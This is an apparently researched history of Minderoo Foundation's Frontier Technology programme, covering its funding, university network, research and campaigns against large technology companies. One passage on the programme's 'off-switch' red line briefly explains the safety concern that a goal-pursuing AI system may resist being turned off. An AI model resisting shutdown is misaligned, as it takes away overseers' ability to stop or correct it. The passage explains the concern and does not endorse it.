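# Minderoo Foundation's Frontier Technology initiative: origins, aims and course

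## Why a mining family's foundation started a technology programme

Frontier Technology was a programme of Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropic organisation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest. It started in 2019, and by 2024 it no longer existed under that name. It aimed to make technology companies answerable for harm they cause with personal data and artificial intelligence (AI). It paid for research at universities in Australia, Britain and the United States, and ran its own campaigns. The money came from iron ore rather than software, and Minderoo emphasised this difference when it explained why it had entered the field.

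### The Forrests and their foundation

Minderoo Foundation began in 2001 as the Australian Children's Trust, a children's wellbeing charity, according to *Our leadership*, a page on its website. Andrew Forrest owes his fortune to Fortescue, the iron ore company he founded. In 2013 the Forrests became the first Australians to sign the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. In May 2019 the couple announced a further gift of A$655 million to the foundation. Barker (2019) reported in *A Greater GOOD*, for Forbes Asia, that this brought their total giving to A$1.5 billion. Another A$520 million followed in 2020.

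The foundation, based in Perth, divides its work into standing programmes it calls initiatives, each with its own staff, budget and goal. Walk Free works against modern slavery, Flourishing Oceans against overfishing and marine pollution, Thrive by Five for better early childhood education, and Generation One for equal employment of Indigenous Australians. Minderoo Foundation's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) lists a research arm and seven initiatives, the newest of which is Frontier Technology. The foundation then had 85 employees in seven locations and had just appointed its first chief executive, Andrew Hagger.

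Technology was an unusual subject to add to this list, but Minderoo was already used to funding research and using it to challenge powerful institutions. Walk Free had built its reputation by measuring slavery country by country, and in 2019 its chief executive, Jenn Morris, wanted to go beyond measurement and hold governments and businesses to account. The Forrests presented technology as one of two new challenges for 2019, alongside plastic pollution. They wanted AI and automation to serve "the greater good" and not harm humanity.

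### From talks to a programme, 2018 to 2019

Minderoo Foundation's financial year runs from July to June, so the early work it reported for "the 2019 year" falls mostly between July 2018 and June 2019. Its staff met specialists in AI and technology governance on several continents and received proposals for research partnerships from major universities. They also planned a series of "AI Eminent Thinkers" forums in Beijing, Perth and Washington. Alice Dawkins, who helped to establish the programme, had studied Chinese entrepreneurship and AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alice Dawkins*.

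The foundation also hosted a workshop at Forrest Hall on Australia's position, led by the philosopher Huw Price. Price was academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. According to ANU School of Philosophy's *Public Lecture*, he also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies dangers that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. So at least one of Minderoo's early advisers came from the part of the field concerned with catastrophic risks. Minderoo published no account of the workshop's discussions.

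Minderoo recruited Julia Powles, an Australian lawyer, to lead the programme. She has a first degree in science, a law degree from the University of Western Australia, and postgraduate law degrees from Oxford and Cambridge. She had worked at the World Intellectual Property Organization and The Guardian, and came to Minderoo from research posts at Cornell Tech and New York University. In 2018 she was rapporteur of a Council of Europe expert committee on AI and human rights, according to the University of Western Australia's *Julia Powles*.

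Powles was best known for challenging Google. *Julia Powles*, a Stanford PACS profile from a later fellowship, credits her with co-leading "successful public investigations" into the transfer of patient data from Britain's National Health Service to Google's AI company DeepMind, and into a smart-city project by Google's affiliate Sidewalk Labs. The smart-city project never went ahead. She was interested in how technology firms get around existing rules. Minderoo did not name the author of the Frontier Technology chapter in its 2019 annual report, but the chapter's emphasis on law and corporate power is much closer to Powles's work than to Price's.

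Julia Powles was the first chief executive of Frontier Technology in 2019 and was responsible for a portfolio of A$25 million, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Julia Powles*. By August 2020 she had left the job and was directing a new technology policy laboratory at the University of Western Australia, to which Minderoo had given A$4.8 million (University of Western Australia, *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges*, 2020).

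Sources differ on when the programme started. The regulatory news service MLex reported that the foundation created its "tech policy arm" in November 2019, after two conferences on AI governance (Cropp, 2024, *Top Australian official attended secret tech meet funded by mining tycoon*). Minderoo's annual report suggests an earlier start, since it places the recruitment of Powles and the Price workshop in the year that ended in June.

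These accounts are compatible if the earlier one describes preparation and the later one a formal launch. In its annual report, Minderoo Foundation placed the forums in "the coming fiscal year", meaning after 1 July 2019, and promised to launch its first set of projects in 2019–20. The report nevertheless contains a photograph from the first eminent thinkers' meeting, in Beijing, because Minderoo included several projects from outside the financial year, as it says in a note near the front. Cropp did not name his two conferences, but they may well have been two of the three planned forums. If so, the formal founding would have happened when he says it did.

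The Brookings Institution's unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security, a separate effort that Minderoo supported, began at almost the same time, in October 2019 (Brookings Institution, 2025). Minderoo's current web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists that dialogue as the foundation's first work on AI and does not mention the name Frontier Technology.

### The founding argument

Minderoo Foundation began its two-page case for the programme, in its 2019 annual report, by arguing that companies that gather data and build AI face no meaningful accountability. It named Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent as the most powerful of them. Left alone, it said, their technology threatened to have a "dramatic amplifying impact on global inequality".

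In the years before 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies had also noticed the problem and published many statements of principle under headings such as "ethical AI" and "AI for good". Minderoo objected that most of these "have no force". A company that breaks its own principles faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

Minderoo thought the field would not fix this by itself because many AI ethics projects suffered from "industry capture", in which the people who should be scrutinising an industry come to depend on it. The largest technology companies were funding, supporting and promoting a considerable share of the work on AI ethics and governance. Minderoo thought their record on monopoly, accountability and transparency made them unfit for that role, and concluded that the field needed third parties.

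Minderoo also believed that it had "just two to five years" to carry out projects that would define how societies govern AI and data. An outside funder with money available could act in that time. Minderoo said that it wanted to be "an actor, rather than merely a convenor". It thought Australia was a good base because the country was an advanced economy close to Asia and could look at both the risks and the benefits of new technology.

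The complaint about ethics statements is plausible on its face, since a voluntary principle binds nobody, almost by definition. But voluntary principles sometimes lead to binding law, and Minderoo did not consider that possibility. In the foreword to the same annual report, the Forrests expressed their own hope that AI would serve the greater good, which is rather close to the language the chapter dismisses. The claim about industry money is weaker than it could have been, because Minderoo did not estimate how much of the field the companies paid for or give an example of a project whose findings had changed as a result.

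The deadline of two to five years is the least supported part of Minderoo's case. Minderoo did not explain why it chose either figure. Counted from late 2019, the period would have ended at some point between 2021 and 2024. The deadline worked as a reason to spend quickly, but it is hard to assess as a forecast because Minderoo did not describe what would become impossible afterwards.

The last step of the argument also does not follow from the one before it. If industry funding distorts research, then research needs another source of money, but this does not show that a single wealthy family is a neutral source. Governments, universities' own funds or a pool of many donors would also count as third parties. Minderoo supported the last step by asserting its own independence, so the argument depends heavily on whether that assertion is true.

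### Accountability, people and planet, red lines

Minderoo Foundation divided the programme's work into three areas. The first, Accountability, was a response to the "tech-lash", the turn of public opinion against large technology companies in the late 2010s. It covered online tracking and surveillance, algorithms that the people they affect cannot inspect, and the technology industry's unchecked power. Minderoo promised "productive and novel solutions" to these problems but had not yet said what they would be.

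People and Planet was about who gains from automation. Minderoo believed that developers pursue optimisation and efficiency for the benefit of a few, and it wanted to give citizens and communities more say. The work could range from defending the rights of workers and children to measuring the environmental cost of computation, and it included checking whether companies' claims about clean technology were true.

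Under Red Lines, Minderoo set out things that nobody should do. Its examples of where these limits should apply were autonomous vehicles, government decision-making, credit scoring and social services. There were three prohibitions:

- Nobody should build machines "that exist beyond human control, without an 'off-switch'".
- The law should not excuse designers and company directors from liability merely because they acted through code.
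- Companies should not be able to track children, or anyone else, on the strength of one-sided permissions that users click through.

Frontier Technology came closest to the concerns of AI safety research in its demand for an off-switch. Safety researchers who write about off-switches usually focus on the technical problem of building a system that will not resist being turned off. A capable system that pursues a goal may have reason to resist, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Minderoo's demand applies at an earlier stage. It is a rule for the people who build and buy machines, based on the assumption that a switch will work if it is installed.

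That is a sensible assumption for the examples that Minderoo gave. A government can suspend a credit-scoring system or a benefits algorithm if someone has the authority to do so and knows that something has gone wrong. Such cases need a legal duty and a named person to carry it out, which is presumably why Minderoo listed the off-switch next to directors' liability. Minderoo did not say who should control the switch, who should test it, or which law should require it.

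Forrest did speak of control in broader terms, saying in the same chapter that people in the digital realm are "like mice in a laboratory where no-one is in control". But the programme focused mainly on rights, legal liability and the power of a few companies, and this focus was stronger a year later. Minderoo Foundation's *2020 Annual Report* (2020) no longer mentioned the off-switch in its chapter on the programme. It described the programme's task as tackling "lawlessness in the tech ecosystem" and listed three aims: new laws to govern large technology companies, technology that communities themselves help to shape, and support for workers' organisations.

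### The claim to have no vested interests

Minderoo described itself in 2019 as an independent philanthropy outside the technology world, "with no vested interests in any specific technology policy or outcome". This is partly fair, because the foundation did not sell advertising, run a social network or develop AI models, and it did not depend on grants from companies that did. It was much freer to criticise Google or Facebook than an ethics institute funded by either company would be.

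The claim is broader than that, though, and the same annual report gives grounds for an objection. Minderoo Foundation explained some seventy pages earlier that its income came from the Forrests' group of businesses and from dividends on its shares in Fortescue. Fortescue was one of the most automated mining companies in the world. In 2012 it became the first company to use Caterpillar's driverless haulage system commercially, and by September 2019 it had 137 autonomous trucks, according to International Mining's *Fortescue’s autonomous truck fleet passes billion tonne mark* (2019). It planned to make its haulage fully autonomous by the middle of 2020. In June of that year, Fortescue (2020) reported that it had converted 168 trucks and that productivity had risen by more than 30 per cent.

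Several of Frontier Technology's subjects therefore bore directly on Fortescue, the company that paid for it. Fortescue has a stake in rules for autonomous vehicles, in what employers owe workers whose jobs they automate, and in whether directors are liable for what a machine does. Now that it is an energy company as well as a miner, it also has a stake in the scrutiny of clean-technology claims. The Forrests stayed involved in the foundation after funding it, and were still its co-chairs in 2020.

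There is no evidence that Fortescue influenced what Frontier Technology studied or whom it funded, and a programme designed to protect the company would be unlikely to have put autonomous vehicles and directors' liability on its list of red lines. A more accurate claim would have been that Minderoo was independent of the companies it meant to criticise. Minderoo had an interest in technology policy because it part-owned Fortescue, which buys and uses a lot of automation, but neither the 2019 nor the 2020 chapter on Frontier Technology mentions the company.

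The closest thing to a reply came from Forrest at a business summit in Sydney in 2026. AAP's *Fortescue founder losing sleep over AI nightmares* reports that he praised AI for helping Fortescue balance its electricity grid in the Pilbara, the mining region in the north of Western Australia, and then called the technology "very dangerous". Fortescue had over 200 autonomous trucks by then, and Forrest cited its difficulties with its own software as a reason for his alarm. His argument implies that using AI makes a funder better informed about it. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the funder has no stake in it.

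Forrest also had a personal quarrel with Facebook, one of the companies that Minderoo named. Fraudsters had been using his image in Facebook advertisements for fake cryptocurrency investments, and he wrote an open letter of complaint to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. *Twiggy Forrest piles on Facebook over fake ads* (Cheik-Hussein, 2019) quotes the letter: "This is abhorrent and you can stop it." The West Australian's *Andrew Forrest takes Facebook’s Mark Zuckerberg to task over scam advertisements* dates it to 8 November, the same month that Cropp gives for the initiative's founding.

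The letter cannot have been the origin of the programme, because Minderoo had already been consulting experts and looking for a leader for months. But the dispute, which Forrest later took to court, gave the foundation's main donor a direct interest in stricter legal rules for Facebook. Many victims of the same frauds shared that interest.

### A mid-sized initiative

Frontier Technology was neither a token effort nor one of Minderoo's largest. The foundation breaks down its project spending by initiative in Minderoo Foundation's *2020/21 Financial Report* (2021), and the first two full years look like this next to three other initiatives:

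| Initiative | 2019–20 (A$ million) | Share of total | 2020–21 (A$ million) | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walk Free | 12.62 | 13.2% | 10.58 | 9.6% |
| Frontier Technology | 8.36 | 8.8% | 8.24 | 7.5% |
| Thrive by Five | 5.74 | 6.0% | 11.02 | 10.1% |
| Generation One | 2.51 | 2.6% | 2.32 | 2.1% |
| All projects and partnerships | 95.53 | 100% | 109.60 | 100% |

In both years Frontier Technology had the seventh-largest budget in the foundation. It received more than three times as much as Generation One, one of Minderoo's better-known causes in Australia. The initiative's spending then stayed almost level while the foundation's total rose by about 15 per cent. The growth went to other programmes, such as Thrive by Five, whose budget nearly doubled, and fire and flood resilience, whose budget rose from A$9.5 million to A$19.5 million after the bushfires of 2019–20.

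Each figure includes a share of Minderoo Foundation's central support costs, which the foundation allocated by the number of agreements, invoices and staff, so the figures are not totals of grants paid out. On this basis, Frontier Technology cost A$16.6 million over the two years. This is consistent with the A$25 million portfolio in Powles's profile if the larger sum covered commitments over several years, but the profile doesn't give a period.

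### Welfare and the Cashless Debit Card

Two initiatives in Minderoo Foundation's 2020 annual report dealt with technology and welfare payments. One was Frontier Technology, and in its chapter Minderoo gave examples of the damage that unpredictable and unexplained AI products were already doing. It said that police were arresting the wrong people, banks were refusing loans on faulty data, and governments "mistakenly penalise welfare recipients". Minderoo did not say which governments or systems it meant.

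Minderoo's Generation One was supporting the expansion of the Cashless Debit Card, an Australian government scheme that placed 80 per cent of a welfare recipient's payments on a bank card that could not be used to buy alcohol, drugs or gambling products. Minderoo argued that Indigenous elders and community leaders had asked for the card in the first trial areas, and that families who used it were spending more on food, bills and children's clothes. In February 2020 Generation One set up a working group on the card's technology, which Minderoo ran jointly with the federal Department of Social Services. One of the group's tasks was to extend "product-level blocking", so that a shop's payment terminal would refuse particular goods.

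Frontier Technology criticised software that makes wrong or unexplained decisions about individuals, whereas the card applied one fixed restriction to everyone on it. Minderoo did not discuss the card in the Frontier Technology chapter, or automated penalties in the Generation One chapter.

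## The university network: who was funded and to do what

In August 2020 Minderoo responded to what it saw as a problem with industry-funded ethics research by launching a set of university grants called the Tech Impact Network. The first grants totalled A$20 million (then about US$14 million) for five years of work, according to the launch announcement carried in Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global ‘Tech Impact Network’*. Fiona David, Minderoo's research chair, said in the announcement that the foundation had looked at work on AI ethics around the world and found "a massive problem of industry capture". She thought the field needed more support for experts and activists who had been "unflinching" about the industry, and better connections between them.

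Minderoo chose the recipients itself, and there is no sign of an open competition. The University of Oxford called Julia Powles the "architect of the Tech Impact Network" in *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*. She had studied or worked at all five universities except the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

| What Minderoo funded | University | Leading figures | Known grant |
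|---|---|---|---|
| Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy | Cambridge | John Naughton and Steven Connor, later Gina Neff | – |
| Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab | Western Australia | Julia Powles, Jacqueline Alderson | A$4.8 million |
| Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power | UCLA | Safiya Noble, Sarah T. Roberts | US$2.9 million |
| Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Society | New York University | Meredith Whittaker | – |
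| Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance | Oxford | – | – |

At the exchange rate in the launch announcement, the UCLA grant was worth about A$4.1 million. That leaves roughly A$11 million for Cambridge, New York and Oxford if Minderoo paid out the whole sum. Spread evenly over five years, A$20 million would have been A$4 million a year, about half of Frontier Technology's annual cost.

In early 2025 Minderoo Foundation's web page about AI said it had "committed" A$20 million in 2020. By mid-2026 the foundation had dropped the figure and described the network as a collaboration on "AI bias and technology-related harms". It gave no reason for the change. The amount paid may differ from the amount committed, and at least one of the five centres received Minderoo gifts in only two years.

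### The programme of 2020

Minderoo gave the network three themes. Under "tackling lawlessness", the foundation aimed to increase the number of jurisdictions whose laws, policies and practices govern large technology companies effectively and protect human rights. Powles argued that no jurisdiction yet did this. That is a strong claim, since the European Union's data protection regulation had applied since 2018, and it depends on what counts as "effectively". Cashman (2021) made a milder claim in *How the "Future Says_" Initiative is Working to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, that many of the industry's practices are legal only because nobody has written the rules.

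Under "empowering workers", Minderoo aimed to give expertise and support to existing workers' rights organisations in "hotspot" locations around the world. Under "reimagining tech", it wanted to use art and communications to change how the public pictured the future, and to put communities "back in the driver's seat". Only the first theme had a countable aim, and Minderoo did not set a target number for it.

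Minderoo wanted quick reform in return for its funding. Oxford described the network's task as tackling lawlessness in the technology ecosystem "within the next five years". That is a short time to recruit doctoral students, finish their research and change the law. The researchers would build an intellectual movement, and Frontier Technology would carry their findings to the public as a "unit of advocacy excellence".

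Minderoo created an online brand, Future Says_, and commissioned five explanatory videos and a trailer from Partizan, a Los Angeles production company. The brand also had a group of academics, entrepreneurs and researchers called the "Playmakers". One of them, Khadijah Abdurahman, campaigned against a predictive system used in New York City's welfare services. The system had affected her own family, and the families it affected could not inspect how it worked. She wanted activists and legal scholars to help redesign such services.

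In its 2020 annual report, Minderoo Foundation wrote that the network was "already uncovering evidence" of human rights violations by technology companies. The claim was early, since the Western Australian lab had started work only that October and the Cambridge centre did not formally launch until September 2021. Minderoo was probably counting research that its scholars had done before it funded them.

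### AI @ Work

One report, *AI @ Work*, did come out with the launch. Neff, McGrath and Prakash, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how AI fails in ordinary workplaces. They collected more than 400 news, academic and industry articles, mostly from January 2019 to May 2020, and searched specifically for cases in which AI had failed to work as promised. They then summarised the stories in a grid and looked for recurring problems.

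They sorted the problems into three kinds. Integration problems arise when a workplace differs from the conditions developers built a system for. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease was 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory, but nurses in Thai clinics took photographs quickly and in poor light, and the software rejected many of them. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, a system for predicting pneumonia had learned to tell portable X-rays from those taken in the radiology department. Doctors there used portable machines for sicker patients, so the shortcut worked at Mount Sinai but failed at other hospitals.

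Reliance problems come from trusting AI too much or too little. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that discriminated against women, and most critics blamed the old résumés the company had trained it on. Neff and colleagues also pointed to the tool's design, which rated people from one to five, much like products on Amazon's website, to cut a large pool of applicants to a handful.

Transparency problems arise when companies hide who does the work. Amazon's terms for its home security cameras, for example, did not mention that workers in India and Romania watched footage to train the software. Neff and colleagues recommended more training for workers, clearer statements about data, and a "Made in" label for AI like the one on clothing.

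The method can show how AI fails but not how often it fails. Neff and colleagues acknowledged that they had looked for counter-narratives, used only published accounts and read mainly English sources. They nevertheless wrote in their summary that AI is "frequently ineffective", which a collection of failures cannot establish. Some of their technical judgements are also out of date, such as the choice of a 2020 Facebook chatbot as an example of the most advanced conversational AI.

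It is also doubtful that the report was a product of the grants. Work on it began in March 2020, five months before the launch, and the report credits Minderoo only for help with layout and design. In a shorter article for the institute, also titled *AI @ Work*, Neff (2020) described the report as published "in conjunction with" Future Says_.

### Cambridge and the Online Safety Bill

Naughton, the Observer's technology columnist, founded the Cambridge centre with Steven Connor, who directed the university's humanities research centre. The Minderoo centre first planned to counter public ignorance about technology and to work with the Financial Times, the Guardian and Observer, and the Economist to strengthen reporting on it, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH*. Naughton thought that regulators should focus on technology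 companies' business model, which he called the "pinch point".

Neff came from Oxford to become executive director, and by March 2022 the centre had eight staff. Its clearest attempt to influence a law concerned the British government's draft Online Safety Bill, which set out duties for internet companies to protect their users. In autumn 2021 Damian Collins MP, chair of the joint committee examining the bill, and the committee's clerk asked the centre to help run a workshop, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Annual report 2021-2022* (2022).

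The two-hour workshop in October brought together 32 people from the committee, the responsible ministry, the regulator Ofcom, companies, universities and civil society. They discussed "safety by design", the principle that a company should build protection into a service from the start instead of removing harmful material afterwards. The centre then submitted written evidence recommending clear definitions of harm, clarity about the regulator's powers, and a role for marginalised groups in drawing up codes of conduct.

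The committee acknowledged the centre's contribution at the start of its report, and the centre states that the committee adopted many of its recommendations. The acknowledgement is good evidence that the committee listened, but weaker evidence that the centre influenced it, because others could easily have asked for clear definitions too, and the centre was judging its own impact. Still, the invitation came from Parliament, and Minderoo had in mind this kind of route from research to law.

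The centre also worked on subjects outside the 2020 programme. For *The Cost of Convenience*, it invited more than 35 people to a workshop on the environmental effects of digital technology and published 12 short essays as a zine. By 2022 it had four themes of its own: public understanding, work, the environment and trust. Of these, only work directly matches one of Minderoo's three themes, so the centre evidently had room to set its own agenda.

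### The lighthouse centre

Minderoo called the lab at the University of Western Australia (UWA) the "lighthouse centre" for all of Frontier Technology's research. The lab led the work on lawlessness and coordinated the other four programmes. Powles ran it from the law school with Jacqueline Alderson, a specialist in machine learning for health and sport.

Part of the lab's money went into a fund for projects elsewhere. The University of Western Australia (UWA) announced three at the launch. Kimberlee Weatherall at the University of Sydney would study new remedies in private law, under which people and companies sue one another. Will Bateman at the Australian National University would look at public law, which limits what governments may do. The Australian Academy of Science took on the governance of data in professional sport, where Alderson had relevant experience. UWA presented the projects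 as steps towards making Australia a model for technology regulation.

The person who designed the network went on to direct its lead centre, with a grant from her former employer. A foundation may reasonably want the person with the plan to carry it out, but it would be useful to know who approved the grant, which the university did not say in its announcement.

### Los Angeles, New York and Oxford

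Minderoo paid for a research hub within UCLA's Center for Critical Internet Inquiry, which Noble and Roberts had founded. According to Sweeney's *Joining the C2i2's Scholarly Council*, they planned to study harm from online platforms, predictive software and advertising-driven content, and the work of digital labourers. Roberts had drawn attention to content moderators, the low-paid workers who remove disturbing material from social media and whom companies tend to hide. Noble told MyNewsLA that she hoped the gift would be "the first of many transformational investments".

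Minderoo funded the technology critic Meredith Whittaker as Minderoo Research Professor at New York University. She had worked at Google for over a decade and helped to organise its workers before she left. At the university she was also faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI that she had co-founded. In January 2021 she and Nantina Vgontzas argued in an essay in the American magazine The Nation that the political left must compete for control of algorithms, data and infrastructure. While she held the Minderoo post, she also advised the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission on AI, according to *Meredith Whittaker*, a profile on a conference website. The commission is one of the few agencies with the power to act against large technology companies.

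Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI received a fund for small "experimental" grants. The university wanted to bring other disciplines into AI ethics, and Powles called for "theatre" and "poetry" as well as scholars of history, labour and inequality. The institute was a less confrontational setting than the others, and it intended to bring humanities scholars together with people who develop and use AI, including in business.

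### How independent the researchers were

The UWA Tech & Policy Lab, as the Western Australian centre is now called, describes Minderoo's money as "independent gift funding" and promises its researchers freedom from external influence. Oxford also called its money a gift. A gift usually leaves a university freer than a research contract, under which the funder pays for agreed work. The AI Now Institute says it does not let past or present funders dictate its research areas or influence its findings. These are general assurances from the recipients, and the gift agreements do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether Minderoo could see work before publication or stop paying if it disliked the results.

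Minderoo needed such powers less because it had chosen people who already agreed with it about the technology companies. It could leave them alone and still expect critical research. A funder can shape a field by choosing whom to support, so Minderoo's own objection to industry money applies here too, though this does not make the research wrong.

AI Now also complicates the idea of industry capture. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, lists Microsoft Research and Google's DeepMind, as well as Minderoo, among AI Now's past funders. If that is right, AI Now, one of the industry's best-known critics, continued to criticize the industry after taking its money.

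### What became of the five

By 2022 the universities received only a passing mention in Minderoo Foundation's *Frontier Technology* (2022), a chapter of that year's annual report that deals mainly with campaigns. The lighthouse centre, the UWA Tech & Policy Lab, says that Minderoo funded it only in 2020 and 2021 and that it has "no ongoing affiliation" with the foundation. It does not explain why the funding ended so far short of five years.

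The lab has done well without it. The university made the lab a strategic research centre in November 2023, and it now has a team of 20 and funding from government, industry and the university. It still describes its purpose as "tackling lawlessness" and calls its staff "Playmakers". It still works with Noble and Roberts, though its listed partner at Cambridge is a computing research group rather than the Minderoo centre.

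AI Now became an independent organisation in mid-2022 and accepts no corporate money. Whittaker left her professorship to become president of Signal, an encrypted messaging service that Minderoo later supported. She remains AI Now's chief advisor. As of June 2024, InfluenceWatch does not list Minderoo among the institute's funders.

The situation at UCLA is less clear. In mid-2026 Sarah T. Roberts's UCLA staff profile still listed her as co-director of the Minderoo initiative, but the website of the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry had shrunk to a one-sentence description and a contact address. Noble now directs a separate Center on Race & Digital Justice. The Minderoo titles may have outlasted the grant, and there is no sign of a second grant. It is also unclear how many grants the Oxford fund made, or whether it still exists.

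Only Cambridge is known to have received a new Minderoo grant. Naughton says the original funding was for five years, so it would have ended in about 2025. On 20 July 2026 the centre joined the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL), which works with business leaders, with a further £3 million from Minderoo over three years. Neff remains in charge of the centre. According to CISL's *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026), the partnership aims to help businesses "navigate the AI transition" and to conduct research that informs policy and strengthens democratic institutions. In 2020 Minderoo wanted its scholars to keep their distance from industry, but it is now paying for the Cambridge centre to work with companies.

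## From research to campaigns against technology companies

In 2021 Frontier Technology itself started to put pressure on technology companies. It kept its university partners but also paid for a test of Facebook's advertising system, backed a change in employment law, supported investors who challenged company boards and bargained with Google. In that year's annual report, Minderoo Foundation (2021) wrote that it wanted to be "an active part of the solution" rather than just talk about the problems.

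Emma McDonald, an Australian media lawyer, became the public face of this work. She had been the chief lawyer for several television and media companies, run public affairs for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, and advised a Cabinet minister on media policy, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Emma McDonald*. Her experience was in negotiation, media regulation and dealing with governments, whereas Powles had become known for research and public investigations.

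The date of her appointment is unclear. She was speaking for Frontier Technology as its director by 22 November 2021, in BusinessLIVE's *Australian publishers boosted in fight with Google and Facebook* (2021). Four days later, Turvill (2021) gave her title as director of policy in *Why 18 Australian news minnows (and a billionaire’s charity) are clubbing together*. By then the Facebook research had been published and the employment law had passed, so Frontier Technology may have begun turning to campaigning before she took over.

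The programme's aims also changed in 2021, when Minderoo replaced the previous year's three themes with transparency, accountability and rights. It argued that the public knows little about how large technology companies operate, and that strong public institutions should protect people so that they do not have to choose between their rights and taking part in digital life. In 2022 Minderoo Foundation said the programme's mission was to "dismantle the power imbalance between big tech and society". A power imbalance cannot be counted, and Minderoo did not say how it would know that it had dismantled one, so success in this mission is harder to judge than the results of individual campaigns.

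### Testing Facebook's advertising to teenagers

Minderoo commissioned and paid for a study of how Facebook sold advertisers access to users aged 13 to 17. Reset Australia, a group that campaigns for regulation of digital platforms, carried out the study in March 2021 and published it in April as *Profiling Children for Advertising* (Williams, McIntosh and Farthing, 2021).

Using a page left over from an earlier experiment, they searched Facebook's advertising tool, as an advertiser would, for interests that seemed unsuitable for teenagers. Facebook infers these interests from what people like, share and look at. For each interest, the tool estimated how many Australians aged 13 to 17 an advertiser could target and how many of them A$100 of advertising would reach.

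The researchers then wrote what they called "dubious ads" for these groups and asked Facebook to approve them for Instagram, which it owns. They scheduled the ads several months ahead, set a rule to switch off any that reached a single person, and deleted them once Facebook had decided, so no teenager saw them.

| Interest | Australians aged 13–17 in the group | Estimated cost of reaching 1,000 (A$) | Facebook's decision |
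|---|---:|---:|---|
| Fast food | 140,000 | 1.18 | Approved |
| Alcohol | 52,000 | 3.03 | Approved |
| Gambling | 14,000 | 11.24 | Approved |
| Extreme weight loss | 3,600 | 38.46 | Approved |
| Online dating services | 3,300 | 55.56 | Approved (girls only) |
| Sports Illustrated | 1,400 | 115.47 | Approved |
| Cigarettes | Under 1,000 | 138.50 | One approved, two rejected |

Facebook approved seven of the nine advertisements shown in the study. The one for girls interested in online dating encouraged them to chat with wealthy men, and the one for teenagers interested in gambling offered prizes in the style of a mobile game. Because Facebook rejected the other two, Williams and colleagues inferred that its review process was running and that the approvals were real decisions. The inference is fair, although they acknowledged that Facebook might still have caught an approved advertisement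 before or soon after it ran.

The test shows that harmful advertisements could get through, but not how often they did, because the researchers wrote a small set of them for the purpose. The researchers also priced each group of teenagers with the same A$100, which would have reached more than half the people in almost any group. Small groups therefore look expensive because the same sum covers fewer people, which is why Facebook seems to charge far more for teenagers interested in smoking than for those interested in alcohol.

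Minderoo Foundation slightly overstated the findings when it wrote that advertisers "were able to target these children" with harmful products such as alcohol and vapes. Facebook had sold access to the groups and approved most of the advertisements, but the researchers did not run any of them.

Reset Australia also surveyed 400 Facebook and Instagram users aged 16 and 17, of whom 77.8 per cent were concerned about how much data companies collect on them. Williams and colleagues wrote in their summary that 65.2 per cent of the 400 disapproved of profiling for advertising or had concerns about it, but only 274 people answered that question. The respondents had also chosen to take part. The survey is decent evidence that many teenagers dislike such profiling, but the exact percentages may not hold for teenagers in general.

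### Facebook's reply and the retest

Facebook announced in July 2021 that it would stop letting advertisers target teenagers by interests of this kind. It called the change "precautionary" and said it had listened to advocates for young people, according to Reset Australia's *Facebook still misusing young people's data*. The change came three months after the study and addressed exactly what the study had criticised, so the research probably contributed. But Facebook had other reasons to act, since Britain had already adopted a children's data code, Ireland was preparing one, and a United Nations committee had recommended that countries ban profiling children for commercial purposes.

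Minderoo reported that new research in September found Facebook was still approving harmful advertisements for children. It said this contradicted the company's public statements and its executives' sworn testimony to the US Congress. Senator Ed Markey cited the research in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, and it came up at congressional hearings with Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who had leaked internal documents.

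None of Frontier Technology's other work is known to have reached this far, but Minderoo's share of the credit is uncertain. Minderoo did not say who ran or paid for the September retest, and it is unclear whether Markey relied on the April study, the retest or both. Haugen's documents would have brought Facebook's treatment of teenagers before Congress in any case.

The two rounds of research also concern different safeguards. The first round concerns a limit on which teenagers advertisers may target, and the retest concerns a check on what advertisements contain. Facebook's July announcement, as Reset Australia described it, was about targeting, so Facebook could have kept that promise and still failed the retest.

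After the July change, advertisers could no longer choose teenagers by interest, but a later study by Elena Yi-Ching Ho and Rys Farthing for Reset Australia found that Facebook's own AI still used the same personal data to decide which teenagers saw an advertisement. If that is right, the April study had led Facebook to remove an option from its advertising tool, but the profiling behind it continued.

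Minderoo and its partners wanted a law to address the profiling. Their proposed Children's Data Code would have allowed companies to collect and use the data of people under 18 only in the child's best interests, with a strong regulator to enforce it. Reset Australia was arguing for such rules in the government's review of the Privacy Act, according to InnovationAus' *Facebook tracks teenagers for alcohol, gambling*. The campaign did not originate the idea, since ministers had already announced in March 2019 that they would add specific rules for children to the act, but it may have kept the idea under consideration until Parliament legislated five years later. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 requires the privacy regulator to write a children's online privacy code.

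### The Silenced No More Act

Frontier Technology's second campaign of 2021 was about non-disclosure agreements. Ifeoma Ozoma had broken one to speak publicly about the racism and sexism she said she had experienced at Pinterest, the image-sharing company. She then co-sponsored California's Silenced No More Act, a bill to stop employers from using such agreements to hide discrimination and harassment. The governor signed the bill in October 2021.

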